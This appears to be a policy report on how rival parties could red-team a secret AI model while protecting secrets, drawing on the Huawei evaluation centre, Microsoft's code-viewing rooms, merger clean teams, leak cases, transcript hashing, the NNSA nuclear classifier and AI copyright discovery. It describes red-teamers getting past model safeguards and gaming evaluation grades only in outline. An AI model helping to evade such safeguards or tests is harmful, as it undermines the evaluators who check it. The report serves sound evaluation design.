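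A tester who can't see the model's probabilities and can send only a limited number of prompts may miss rare failures. Suppose the first word of an answer decides whether the model refuses, and the model has a 0.8% chance of starting a harmful answer. If the tester could see the probabilities, she might find this with one prompt. Without them, she would again need 373 runs, far more than a cap of 200 would allow. The loader could instead report the chance of a refusal in one of eight bands, such as "between 99% and 99.9%". Each report would carry only three bits, too little to help much in reconstructing the final layer, but it would immediately show her which prompts to spend more time on.

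## Whether vetting and confinement can bind the testers

Testers leave the building with whatever they remember, no matter how the owner controls the conversation. The owner can reduce that risk by helping to choose the testers, searching them on the way in and out, and restricting their work afterwards. Enclave tests offer no experience for judging these measures, but governments have inspected foreign companies' secret software for more than 20 years, and companies that plan to merge routinely let a few people see a competitor's secrets.

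### The Huawei centre

In November 2010, the Chinese manufacturer Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, England, by agreement with the British government. Britain's telephone networks used a lot of Huawei equipment, and the government wanted specialists to look for weaknesses in it. Huawei owned the centre, and the staff worked for the centre rather than for the government.

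Parliament's intelligence committee warned in 2013 that a "self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to provide enough assurance, as quoted in Information Age's *MPs unconvinced by Huawei's cyber security unit*. The committee wanted the unit's staff to be employees of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. At a minimum, it wanted stronger oversight and more government involvement in choosing them, according to the UK National Security Adviser's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013).

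The government took the milder course and set up an oversight board in 2014. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) includes the board's terms of reference. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired the board, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Members tried to agree, but GCHQ decided if they could not. GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's senior staff.

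All staff needed Developed Vetting, the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers, and the NCSC sponsored their applications. Recruits worked under escort until they were cleared, which typically took six months. The building also needed approval from both British security teams, who judged it secure enough for the work, and Huawei's headquarters, which separately accredited it to hold all of the company's source code.

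The staff could read that code and test the equipment on replicas of British operators' networks. According to *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), about 38 staff evaluated 39 products in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues. One 4G base station contained 70 full copies of four versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. A later release had only six copies, but still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. In places, Huawei's programmers had redefined a function labelled "safe" so that it ran an unsafe one, which could easily have misled anyone reading the code. The NCSC blamed poor engineering and did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

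As the centre learned more, the board became less confident. The board's 2017 report, *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre*, concluded that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks were sufficiently mitigated. Two years later, the board could offer only "limited assurance" that anyone could manage the long-term risks, because Huawei had no credible plan to fix its engineering. Even this limited assurance depended on how well the centre understood the defects.

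The board also could not confirm that the code the staff had read was the code running in British networks. Huawei's process for compiling its software was so disorderly that the centre could not reliably reproduce the finished product. By the end of 2019, according to *HCSEC Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), the centre had matched the source code to the finished product for eight product versions. If evaluators tested a model in an enclave and its owner served the public from ordinary machines, they would also face the question of whether the model they tested was the one in use.

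Every year, security-cleared auditors from Ernst & Young checked whether Huawei's headquarters could put pressure on the centre. They generally found that the safeguards worked. One weakness they found was that the managing director controlled the centre's money, hiring and purchasing under a letter of authority from Huawei. The letter expired on 20 December 2020, and Huawei was late in replacing it.

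These audits did not cover physical access to the building or its computers. The public record therefore contains much more evidence about whether Huawei could influence the staff than about whether the staff could have passed Huawei's secrets to the British government. The staff's clearance also came from the British side, so it was little evidence that they would keep secrets from Britain. An AI owner who accepts testers cleared by the evaluator's government would have the same problem.

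The centre normally reported flaws to Huawei, the NCSC and the affected network operators at the same time. But in 2019 it delayed giving Huawei the full details of one flaw because of its national significance, so that British operators could protect themselves first. The owner of a tested model should expect a foreign evaluator to want the same right to delay disclosure.

A third country, the United States, also disrupted the work. Its 2019 trade restrictions on Huawei also covered the centre, because Huawei owned it, and delayed some of the centre's testing tools. To keep the centre running, Huawei and the NCSC agreed in November 2020 to move it into a separate company that Huawei still owned indirectly. Similar restrictions could disrupt a test that depends on American enclave chips.

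The Huawei centre is good evidence that a company will let people cleared by a foreign government study its most valuable code for a decade, and that a small vetted team can find many faults. But Huawei accepted the arrangement to keep selling equipment in Britain, and the owner of a secret military model has no such commercial incentive.

### Microsoft's reading rooms

Microsoft lets governments read the source code of products such as Windows and Office to check for back doors. Microsoft's *Government Security Program* reports more than 100 participating agencies from over 40 countries and international organisations, with four viewing centres worldwide. Microsoft does not clear the visitors itself. Its *Program Overview* requires a participant to be a government body or recognised international organisation that can protect confidential material, and holds an agency that sponsors another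 responsible for the sponsored agency's conduct.

Agencies usually have to study the code through a read-only website before they visit. Microsoft's *Transparency Centers* describes visits of one day to two weeks, on a private network with eight computers. Visitors get a code search engine and a disassembler, which turns a finished program back into readable instructions. They may bring their own software tools with Microsoft's approval. They can compile parts of the code and compare the result with the product Microsoft sells.

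Visitors to Microsoft's centres may take very little out. Reuters' *How Microsoft Is Trying to Calm Fears About Spy 'Back Doors'* (2016) reports that the centre in Brazil allowed no electronics in the viewing room, prevented copying, kept the computers off the internet and later deleted the copies that visitors had inspected. VRT NWS's *Microsoft opens first non-US centre in Brussels* reports that visitors there could not use their own devices even near the rooms.

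Confinement works well here partly because there is so much code. Some products run to 50 million lines, and eight people working eight hours a day for ten days would each have to read about 22 lines a second to cover them all. Visitors depend on search tools to find the parts that matter, and they could memorise only a tiny fraction of what they saw. Reuters noted that it was unclear whether visitors could run analysis deep enough to find a back door.

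Confinement is less effective when testers question a model than when they read code. A tester's best discovery may be a successful attack only a paragraph long, which she can repeat from memory the next day. Her questions can also produce dangerous material that did not exist before, such as corrected instructions for making a toxin, whereas someone reading code sees only what its programmers wrote. Her findings are also harder to check, because a second tester who asks the model the same question may get a different answer, while a second code reader can open the same file.

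Source-code access can fall out of use when political trust declines, as Microsoft's experience in China shows. Microsoft had given the Chinese government access to source code since at least 2003. In 2025, it said its centres there had "long been retired" and nobody had visited one since 2019, as Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports.

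The same article describes suspected leaks from a separate Microsoft programme, which gives security companies early warning of flaws. In 2012, Microsoft accused one Chinese member of breaking its confidentiality agreement, and in 2021 it suspected at least two others. It investigated again in 2025 after attackers broke into more than 400 organisations, though it has not said what it found. Since 2021, Chinese law has required companies and researchers to report any vulnerability they discover to the government within 48 hours.

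A confidentiality agreement offers little protection if the law in a tester's own country obliges her to break it. Microsoft responded to such laws by changing what it shares with companies in those countries. They now get a general written description of a flaw along with the fix, instead of working attack code in advance. The parties to a model test should therefore read each other's disclosure laws before they vet any individual.

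### How clean teams work in mergers

Two companies that plan to merge are still competitors until the deal closes, and competition law limits what they may tell each other. But the buyer needs to know whether the deal makes sense, which can depend on the other company's prices, costs and customer contracts. The companies can solve this problem with a clean team, whose members may see the secret figures because they have no part in their own side's competitive decisions.

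Most members are outside lawyers, accountants or consultants. A company may also appoint retired employees, or current ones whose jobs don't involve pricing, sales, purchasing or product plans. Each side usually approves the other's list, and members sign a confidentiality agreement. They work in a clean room, often a restricted online data room, and lawyers check their reports before any manager reads them. For example, managers might learn that combining two factories would save $40 million a year, but not what the rival pays for steel.

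The separation generally continues until the deal closes. If the deal collapses, employees who saw the data often have to stay out of competing roles for an agreed period, commonly several months to two years. The length depends on how quickly the information loses its value, so last year's price list requires a shorter period than a ten-year product plan.

AI companies could use the same rules for testing each other's models, but they would have trouble deciding which jobs count as competitive. A red-teamer at one company might test a rival's model and then return to work on her own company's safeguards. She would not be setting prices or planning products, but she could copy a defence she had noticed. A strict rule would also bar her from working on safeguards, which is what she does best. An outside testing firm avoids this problem if it assigns different people to competing clients.

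AI changes quickly, so a year of restrictions would probably be enough to protect many facts about a particular model. A training method could stay valuable for longer, and a state might want to hide a weakness in a military model for as long as the model is in service. Harack and colleagues suggest years of restricted employment for confined assessors, which would suit such secrets better than the restrictions usual in a merger.

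Clean teams also rely on outside enforcement. Competition authorities can fine companies that share too much information, so each company's lawyers have a reason to make sure their own side complies. A government that promised a rival to keep its own tester away from intelligence work would have to enforce that promise itself.

### Who could sit at the terminal

The evaluator wants a tester who will search hard and report honestly, while the owner wants one who will forget what they saw, or at least keep quiet about it. The main staffing options meet these two demands to different degrees.

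| Testers | Whom this satisfies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's own staff | The evaluator, who knows their skills and keeps its methods private | They may report the owner's secrets to their employer, and may do so out of loyalty. |
| Nationals of neutral states | Both sides in part | Either side may bribe or threaten them, and their own governments may want the secrets. |
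| Mixed pairs, with one tester from each side | Each side, since it can watch the other | The owner's tester sees the evaluator's methods. Either tester may obstruct the work. |
| Staff approved by both sides | Both sides, if enough good candidates survive | The owner may veto the best testers. Either side may recruit one after approval. |

Using two testers instead of one makes a false report less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each tester has a 2% chance of being dishonest, independently of the other. Both must agree to a false verdict, and the chance that both are dishonest is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.04%. But either can leak a secret alone, and the chance that at least one is dishonest is 1 − 0.98², or about 4%, twice the risk with a single tester. An owner who mainly fears a leak should therefore prefer fewer testers, even though a second would make the verdict more reliable.

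Mixed pairs also undermine the enclave, which keeps the prompts from the owner. If the owner's representative sits beside the tester, the owner can learn every technique she uses. Pairing an evaluator with a neutral tester would avoid this but leave the owner without a representative in the room.

Neutral testers are hard to find, because a country with experienced red-teamers may well be an ally of one side or depend on it for trade or chips. Testers can also face pressure after the test, when they apply for a visa or a job. The parties could choose people from several neutral countries and not announce in advance who will attend, so that outsiders have less time to influence them.

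Joint approval most resembles the arrangement at the Huawei centre, where the British government cleared the staff of a laboratory that Huawei owned. Its main weakness is that an owner with something to hide would veto the testers with the best records, and could cite security concerns without giving details. One way to limit this is to allow each side a fixed number of rejections and then draw names by lot. With 40 candidates and five rejections each, at least 30 would remain, and the owner could not remove all the strongest.

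Two companies in the same country could probably rely on the evaluator's own staff or an outside firm under clean-team rules, because a court can enforce the agreement. Rival states have more reason to accept the delay and expense of joint approval.

### What vetting costs

Developers release new models several times a year, so a tester who applied for clearance when a model came out and waited six months might receive it when that model was already out of date. The pandemic made delays at the Huawei centre worse, and one member of staff was still waiting after 12 months. Evaluators would have to clear a standing group of testers before knowing which models the group would test. They could also borrow people who already hold clearances, as the US government has done with nuclear specialists.

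Even a standing group must keep replacing people who leave. Six people resigned from the Huawei centre in 2019, and staff numbers fell to 34 before recovering to 39. If each replacement spends six months under escort, replacing six people involves three person-years of supervised work. The HCSEC Oversight Board expected recruitment to remain difficult because employers wanted more cybersecurity specialists than they could find.

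Vetting further reduces the supply of testers. In 2018 the centre turned away a significant number of potential recruits because of the clearance rules, and removed one person who failed vetting after being hired. The HCSEC Oversight Board described the remaining pool of talent as small. The pool would be smaller still for a model test that needs specialist knowledge. Suppose 200 people are skilled at red-teaming and 20 of them know enough virology to judge a model's answers. If a quarter of those 20 want the job and can pass vetting, the owner could exclude every eligible tester with five rejections.

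Security vetting commonly covers nationality, past residence, finances and criminal record. It may therefore exclude foreigners, people who have moved often, and hackers who once broke the law, some of whom might try attacks that others would not think of.

This may make a red team miss more faults, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of a cleared team and an open one on the same model. In the 2025 prize contest for attacking AI agents, the entrants together succeeded more often than the best individual. This indirectly supports a wide pool, though a larger group succeeds more often even if its members all think alike. Slow vetting would have kept some of the entrants out, but the results don't show whether it would have excluded the ones who found the unusual attacks.

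Other evidence favours small teams with good information. The government testers who broke Anthropic's safeguards had far more information than the outsiders who failed, though the two groups tested different versions. The Huawei centre's team of about 40 also found hundreds of faults, working with the source code and years of practice on one company's products. An owner who insists on vetting could make up for some of the lost variety by giving the cleared testers more documentation.

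The parties could also let uncleared specialists help from outside. The specialists would develop attacks using public models and send them to the cleared tester, who would try them on the secret one. Information would flow only into the session, so the specialists would learn nothing about the owner's model. But they also could not react to its answers, so the cleared tester would have to recognise a promising answer herself and decide how to follow it up.

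### When trusted people leaked

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan, and anyone could download them.

The leak shows that screening helps little when many people hold a copy. If 1,000 people have the weights and each has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking them, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. With ten people it is about 1%. Meta also checked applicants far less thoroughly than governments check people for security clearances.

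The leak of LLaMA's weights is weak evidence about testers who use an enclave, because they never receive the weights. A leaked file is an exact copy that works for everyone who downloads it, whereas a tester can pass on only what she remembers or writes down. Meta was also less protective of its models than most owners who would want an enclave, and it published the weights of LLaMA's successor for general use in July 2023.

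Linwei Ding already had extensive access as a software engineer at Google. Prosecutors said that he moved more than 500 confidential files to a personal account over about a year, starting in May 2022. The files described the chips and software in the data centres where Google trains large AI models. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Chinese start-up offered to make him chief technology officer a few months after the copying began, and he later founded his own company in China. Prosecutors also alleged that while he was in China, an intern used his Google identity card so that he would seem to be at the office.

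A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August, the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). On 1 September, the judge sentenced him on the remaining trade-secret convictions to a year in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

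The case shows that a trusted employee can copy secrets for months without being stopped, and that a record of who entered a building can be false. A tester's login should therefore depend on something harder to lend than a card, such as her face, checked by a guard who knows her. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports the defence's argument that many of the documents were open to a wide range of Google staff and contractors. The jury rejected that defence, but it still gives an owner reason to let testers see only what their test requires.

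Ding was an ordinary employee who copied files, so his case does not show how often vetted testers betray a trust or whether confinement would stop them. It is more useful for judging the courts as a deterrent. Prosecutors had hundreds of files as evidence, yet more than four years passed between the first copying and his sentencing, and they could not prove to the judge's satisfaction that he had meant to help a foreign government. They would have far less evidence against a tester who memorized a single sentence and left.

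## Who may keep, read and publish the transcripts

The transcript is the main evidence of what a tester found in a red-teaming session, and if the model is secret, it may be the only evidence. Each party has reasons to want the transcript and to keep it from the others.

Anyone who reads the prompts in order can learn the evaluator's methods. The answers may reveal the owner's secrets or help a competitor train its own model. In a test of weapons knowledge, they may also include instructions that nobody should circulate. In the television example, the whole attack takes three prompts. The broadcaster needs to see them to repair its assistant, but another reader could immediately try them on a different company's assistant.

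Owners also want to know how the testers behaved. Bucknall and colleagues note that red-teamers may work under a legal safe harbour, where the owner agrees not to penalise them for breaking its usual terms of use if they stay within set limits. The owner could check the record afterwards, but it may want assurance during the test. However, anyone who watches the tester's screen also sees the test.

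A check afterwards can expose much less of the transcript. Suppose a tester breaks the rules in 10 of her 200 exchanges, and a neutral checker reads 30 exchanges chosen at random. The checker has about an 81% chance of seeing at least one violation and leaves the other 85% of the exchanges unread. But if she asks only one forbidden question, the chance falls to 15%, and she will already have the answer by the time of the check. So the owner would need the loader to block any question whose answer alone could do serious harm.

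### Five ways to keep the record

Any agreement about the transcript depends on the tester being unable to make her own copy, so her terminal should save nothing and she should have no phone or camera in the room.

The owner could keep the record, as happens by default when evaluators use an interface that the owner runs. Bucknall and colleagues point out that evaluators who test under voluntary agreements have little power to demand other terms, because the owner can walk away. Failures are easiest to repair under this option, since engineers can replay the exact prompts that caused them. Disputes are harder to settle because the evaluator has no copy to support its claims. Repeat testing suffers most, because the owner could train its model to refuse those particular prompts, and a second test with them would then show an improvement that might not extend to new ones.

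If the evaluator keeps the record, as AVERI did with the answers it graded in the Gemini pilot, it can run the same prompts on each new version and see what has changed. But the owner can fix only the problems the evaluator chooses to describe. In a dispute, the owner would have to answer an accusation without seeing the evidence. The owner would also have to trust the evaluator to protect a collection of its model's answers.

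A neutral body could hold the transcript for both sides. Bucknall and colleagues suggest an intermediary that sees the whole evaluation and tells each party what it needs to know. The intermediary could describe a fault to the owner's engineers, settle a dispute by reading the relevant exchange, and repeat old prompts on a new model without showing them to the owner. Owners may resist giving up this much control, and both sides would have to agree that the intermediary was impartial. It would also need skilled staff and strong security, because an archive covering many models and evaluators would attract spies.

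The loader could also encrypt the transcript and split the key between the owner and the evaluator, so that neither could open the record alone. For a repair, the evaluator could agree to open only the exchange that shows the fault. For a repeat test, both sides could send their parts of the key to an enclave whose approved program reruns the prompts and releases only the number of failures. In a dispute, however, the side that the transcript would embarrass could refuse to open it. To prevent this, the loader could split the key into three parts, any two of which open the record, and give the third to a neutral body. The owner alone could then no longer keep the record closed, but would have to trust the neutral body not to help the evaluator open it without good reason.

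Finally, the parties could destroy the transcript after the verdict. This protects both sides' secrets best, but the owner learns little about what to repair and nobody can check a disputed verdict. The next tester also has to start again. If she finds fewer faults, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model has improved or she is less skilled than the last tester.

A court may also forbid a company to destroy transcripts. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) describes a May 2025 order in a copyright case that required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT records it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered future conversations, so OpenAI could not have avoided it by deleting records automatically. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under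 the Preservation Order* (2025) records the parties' agreement in October to end that continuing duty. In July 2026, a California judge told Anthropic to preserve more than 500 million prompts and outputs, as Mealey's reported in *Anthropic Must Preserve More Than 500 Million Claude Prompts, Outputs, Judge Says* (2026). These orders concerned ordinary use rather than safety tests, but a company that has promised to destroy an evaluator's records could receive a similar one.

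Two companies that mainly want flaws fixed could probably each keep a copy of the transcripts under a contract. Rival states have more reason to use the three-part key, since neither would want the other to hold a readable copy, but each would want to be able to open the transcripts if the other cheated.

### How a hash proves that a transcript is unaltered

A hash can identify a transcript just as it identifies an enclave's software. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3. Its designers intended that nobody could feasibly find two texts with the same hash.

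Suppose a test session ends in March, and the loader hashes the transcript and signs the hash. Both sides publish the hash but not the transcript. In June, the evaluator claims that in exchange 137 the model explained how to disable a safety system. The owner replies that the evaluator has changed the answer. A neutral expert hashes the evaluator's copy and compares the result with the March hash. A match shows that the copy is genuine, because changing even one letter would produce a different hash.

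The loader has to compute the hash, because a tester who computed it could alter the transcript first. The loader should also add a long random number to the text before hashing it. Otherwise, if the text contained only "pass" or "fail", anyone could hash both words and see which one matched.

The parties may want to reveal one exchange and keep the rest secret. To allow this, the loader can hash each of the 200 exchanges separately, with a different random number for each, and then publish a hash of the list of hashes. The evaluator can then prove what happened in exchange 137 by revealing only that exchange, its random number and the list of hashes.

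A hash cannot restore a lost transcript or show that no other sessions took place. An evaluator could run ten sessions and disclose only the one that makes the model look worst. The loader could number the sessions and include each session's hash in the next record, so that a missing session would leave a gap.

### What the US nuclear agency could share

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, found a way to help Anthropic improve its safeguards while keeping the agency's most sensitive knowledge secret. In April 2024, the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet to find out whether people could misuse the model to develop nuclear weapons. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

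After a year of testing, the agency gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that sorts conversations into the two groups.

The two sides then needed conversations to test the classifier on. The agency had to keep some of its knowledge classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' data. Anthropic therefore generated its own test set based on example prompts from the agency. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the size of the set at more than 300 prompts. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and the agency checked whether the labels were right. They repeated this to improve the classifier.

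Anthropic reports that the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. The only errors were therefore the 5.2% of harmful prompts that it missed, and these made up 3.8% of all prompts, so nearly three-quarters of the prompts were harmful. A set of 300 would have contained only about 80 harmless prompts. Even if the true rate of false alarms were 1%, a test of that size would have about a 45% chance of showing none. That rate would produce many false alarms in ordinary use, where nearly all conversations are harmless.

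The classifier produced some false alarms after Anthropic applied it to part of Claude's traffic. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. Anthropic found that a second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running.

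The agency and Anthropic both wanted the model to become safer, but a rival state that found a dangerous ability might prefer to keep the warning signs to itself. A domestic partnership can also break down. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Hegseth ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and Anthropic sued. It is unclear how this affected the nuclear testing, but an owner should decide before testing begins which records it will receive if its relationship with the evaluator breaks down.

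### Court-ordered inspection between opponents

Lawsuits offer a closer parallel to testing by a rival, because a court can make a company reveal its secrets to an opponent. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for copying its articles. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York let the newspaper's side examine ChatGPT's source code under secure conditions, as Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025) describes. The court also approved detailed rules for inspecting training data in its *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2024).

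| Subject | Rule for inspecting OpenAI's training data | How it would suit a model test |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | Inspectors could bring no phones, cameras, computers or drives, except to copy their notes at the end of the day under supervision. | It would stop a tester from making her own transcript. |
| Notes | They could record statistics and name files on a separate computer, but could not copy the data or write in code. | A tester who could not copy answers would have no evidence, so the loader would have to keep the record. |
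| Copies | They could request limited extracts. OpenAI had seven business days to supply them or object, and the court could settle the dispute. | An evaluator could request single exchanges from a sealed transcript. |
| Logs | OpenAI received each person's name five business days ahead. Visitors showed photo identification and signed in and out. | It could apply unchanged. |
| Watching | OpenAI could watch only from outside the room, and only to prevent copying. | A guard could look for hidden devices without reading the prompts. |

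The last rule partly resolves the conflict that Bucknall and colleagues identify. If a tester's screen faces away from the window, a guard behind it can see whether she takes out a phone without being able to read her screen. He therefore cannot tell whether her questions are outside the agreed subjects, so the owner would still need a filter or a later check of the transcript.

In March 2025 the court approved almost the same rules for Microsoft's data, in a second *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025). Evaluators and model owners could likewise start from a standard text instead of negotiating every point.

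Applying the rules caused more trouble. The publishers suing OpenAI say they had nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They also accuse OpenAI of refusing to install some of their software and of stopping searches that were still running. On 14 November 2024, OpenAI engineers erased the search data on one of the two virtual machines the publishers were using. The publishers' lawyers later described the deletion as accidental and wrote that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since 1 November (eDiscovery Today, 2024).

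The publishers' work was vulnerable because it sat on machines that OpenAI controlled. In a model test, the loader could avoid this by sending an encrypted copy of the transcript to a second location after every exchange. Neither side could read the copy alone, and the owner could not erase it.

The parties also argued about how many questions the newspaper could ask the models. Best of AI's *OpenAI accused of trying to profit off AI model inspection in court* (2024) summarises a report that OpenAI capped the number of queries and wanted to charge retail prices for any beyond the cap. Evaluators should agree on the price of extra prompts as well as their number, since a high price can limit a test as much as a cap.

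These disputes had a judge to settle them. Rival states would need to name an arbitrator beforehand and decide what happens if one of them ignores the ruling.

### Failed attempts as evidence

A transcript that contains only successful attacks can mislead readers. OpenAI claimed, according to The Decoder, that someone paid by the New York Times needed tens of thousands of attempts to make OpenAI's models reproduce articles. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks NYT's Prompts, Consultant Deposition in AI Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI was still asking the court for the newspaper's prompts and permission to question its consultant.

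American courts have generally protected prompts that lawyers write while investigating a case, because the prompts reveal how the lawyers think. In Tremblay v. OpenAI (2024), a group of authors had to disclose the successful prompts they relied on but not the failed ones (Akin, *Court Protects AI Prompt Testing as Work Product in Copyright Suit*, 2026). A California judge at first took the same approach when music publishers sued Anthropic over song lyrics. The publishers had handed over 4,659 records of prompts and answers, and the judge did not make them produce the rest.

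The judge ordered more disclosure in December 2025, after the publishers said how they would use their results. They wanted investigators to testify that prompts anyone could write had got past Claude's safeguards. eDiscovery Today's *Anthropic's Requests for Production of Prompts and Outputs Granted in Part* (2026) reports that Anthropic could therefore see all the prompts those witnesses had used since the lawsuit began, including those that failed. For an earlier investigation, which the publishers would use to make a different point, she required only counts of successes and failures. She reasoned that if the publishers were "supplying the numerator", Anthropic was entitled to the denominator.

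Evaluators could follow the same principle. One authenticated example supports a claim that a model can give a dangerous answer, but if an evaluator claims that the safeguards are easy to beat, the owner needs to know how many attempts failed and what the successful ones looked like. The loader could count the attempts and sign the total without revealing any prompts. If three of 200 attempts succeeded, the evaluator could not hide the 197 failures, and the success rate would appear as 1.5%.

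Even a complete transcript doesn't show how often ordinary users would see the same failure. In the lyrics case, the parties assumed that relevant exchanges made up a proportion p = 0.00006 of the total. The number needed to estimate that proportion is roughly

n = z²(1 − p) / (p × e²)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence and e is the margin of error relative to p. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025) set a margin of about 11.3%, which gives roughly 5 million randomly chosen pairs of prompts and answers. Only about 300 of them would be relevant. The publishers' preferred margin of 5% would have required more than 25 million. A red-teamer's 200 deliberately unusual prompts cannot replace such a sample.

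### How much to publish

The public has a claim to know what a test found, but publication ends any secrecy the parties have preserved. The parties can choose among four levels of detail when they publish.

| Level | What readers would learn about the television assistant | What they could check |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | All three prompts and answers | Whether the finding is right, by reading the exchange or repeating the attack |
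| Redacted text | The refusal and the mention of a wedding, with the later questions removed | Part of the exchange, but not how the tester found the death |
| Summary | The assistant revealed a character's death indirectly after three prompts | Only whether the description makes sense |
| Grade | The assistant failed | Nothing |

Publishing a full transcript works best after the owner has repaired the fault, provided that the answers are harmless and the same attack does not work on other models. The evaluator loses a method through publication, because every owner can then prepare for it.

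Redaction keeps some of the evidence, but much depends on who does it. METR's agreement with Anthropic allows only narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public. OpenAI had fewer limits when it redacted ChatGPT records in the Times case. A magistrate judge had ordered it to produce a whole sample of 20 million conversations rather than its own selection from them, National Law Review (2026) reports. OpenAI used an AI tool to make more than 19 billion redactions, an average of nearly 1,000 per conversation. The News Plaintiffs quote the judge as calling the result "unusable" and have asked her to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample. OpenAI denies misrepresenting its ability to search for the publishers' material or violating the order to preserve records, according to *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (Moreno, 2026).

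Redactors should therefore have to give a reason for each type of information they remove. In the lyrics case, the judge let Anthropic apply the strictest confidentiality level only to training data and detailed counts of queries, and put prompts, answers and broader statistics at a lower level. A model owner could similarly hide a clue to its training method without hiding the number of failed attacks.

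Bucknall and colleagues suggest that how open evaluators are about a test should depend on how sensitive it is. Evaluators could publish much of a test of ordinary factual accuracy and keep one on nuclear weapons private. For private tests, an official body could accredit evaluators whose work met its standards, which would give readers of a summary some reason to trust it.

A grade reveals the least, but an owner who knows how evaluators calculate it can still manipulate it. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who measures only the share of true cases that a classifier catches. The owner could raise that share by making the classifier flag almost everything, which would also produce many false alarms. A useful grade would therefore include both the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, as Anthropic's results for the nuclear classifier did.

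For most tests, a summary with the numbers of attempts and successes, the hours worked and the tester's level of access would give readers much more information than a grade while revealing little about any single prompt. The parties could publish the transcript's hash with the summary and set a date for releasing the harmless parts, perhaps when the owner retires the model. If each exchange had its own hash, readers could check that nobody had rewritten the released parts.
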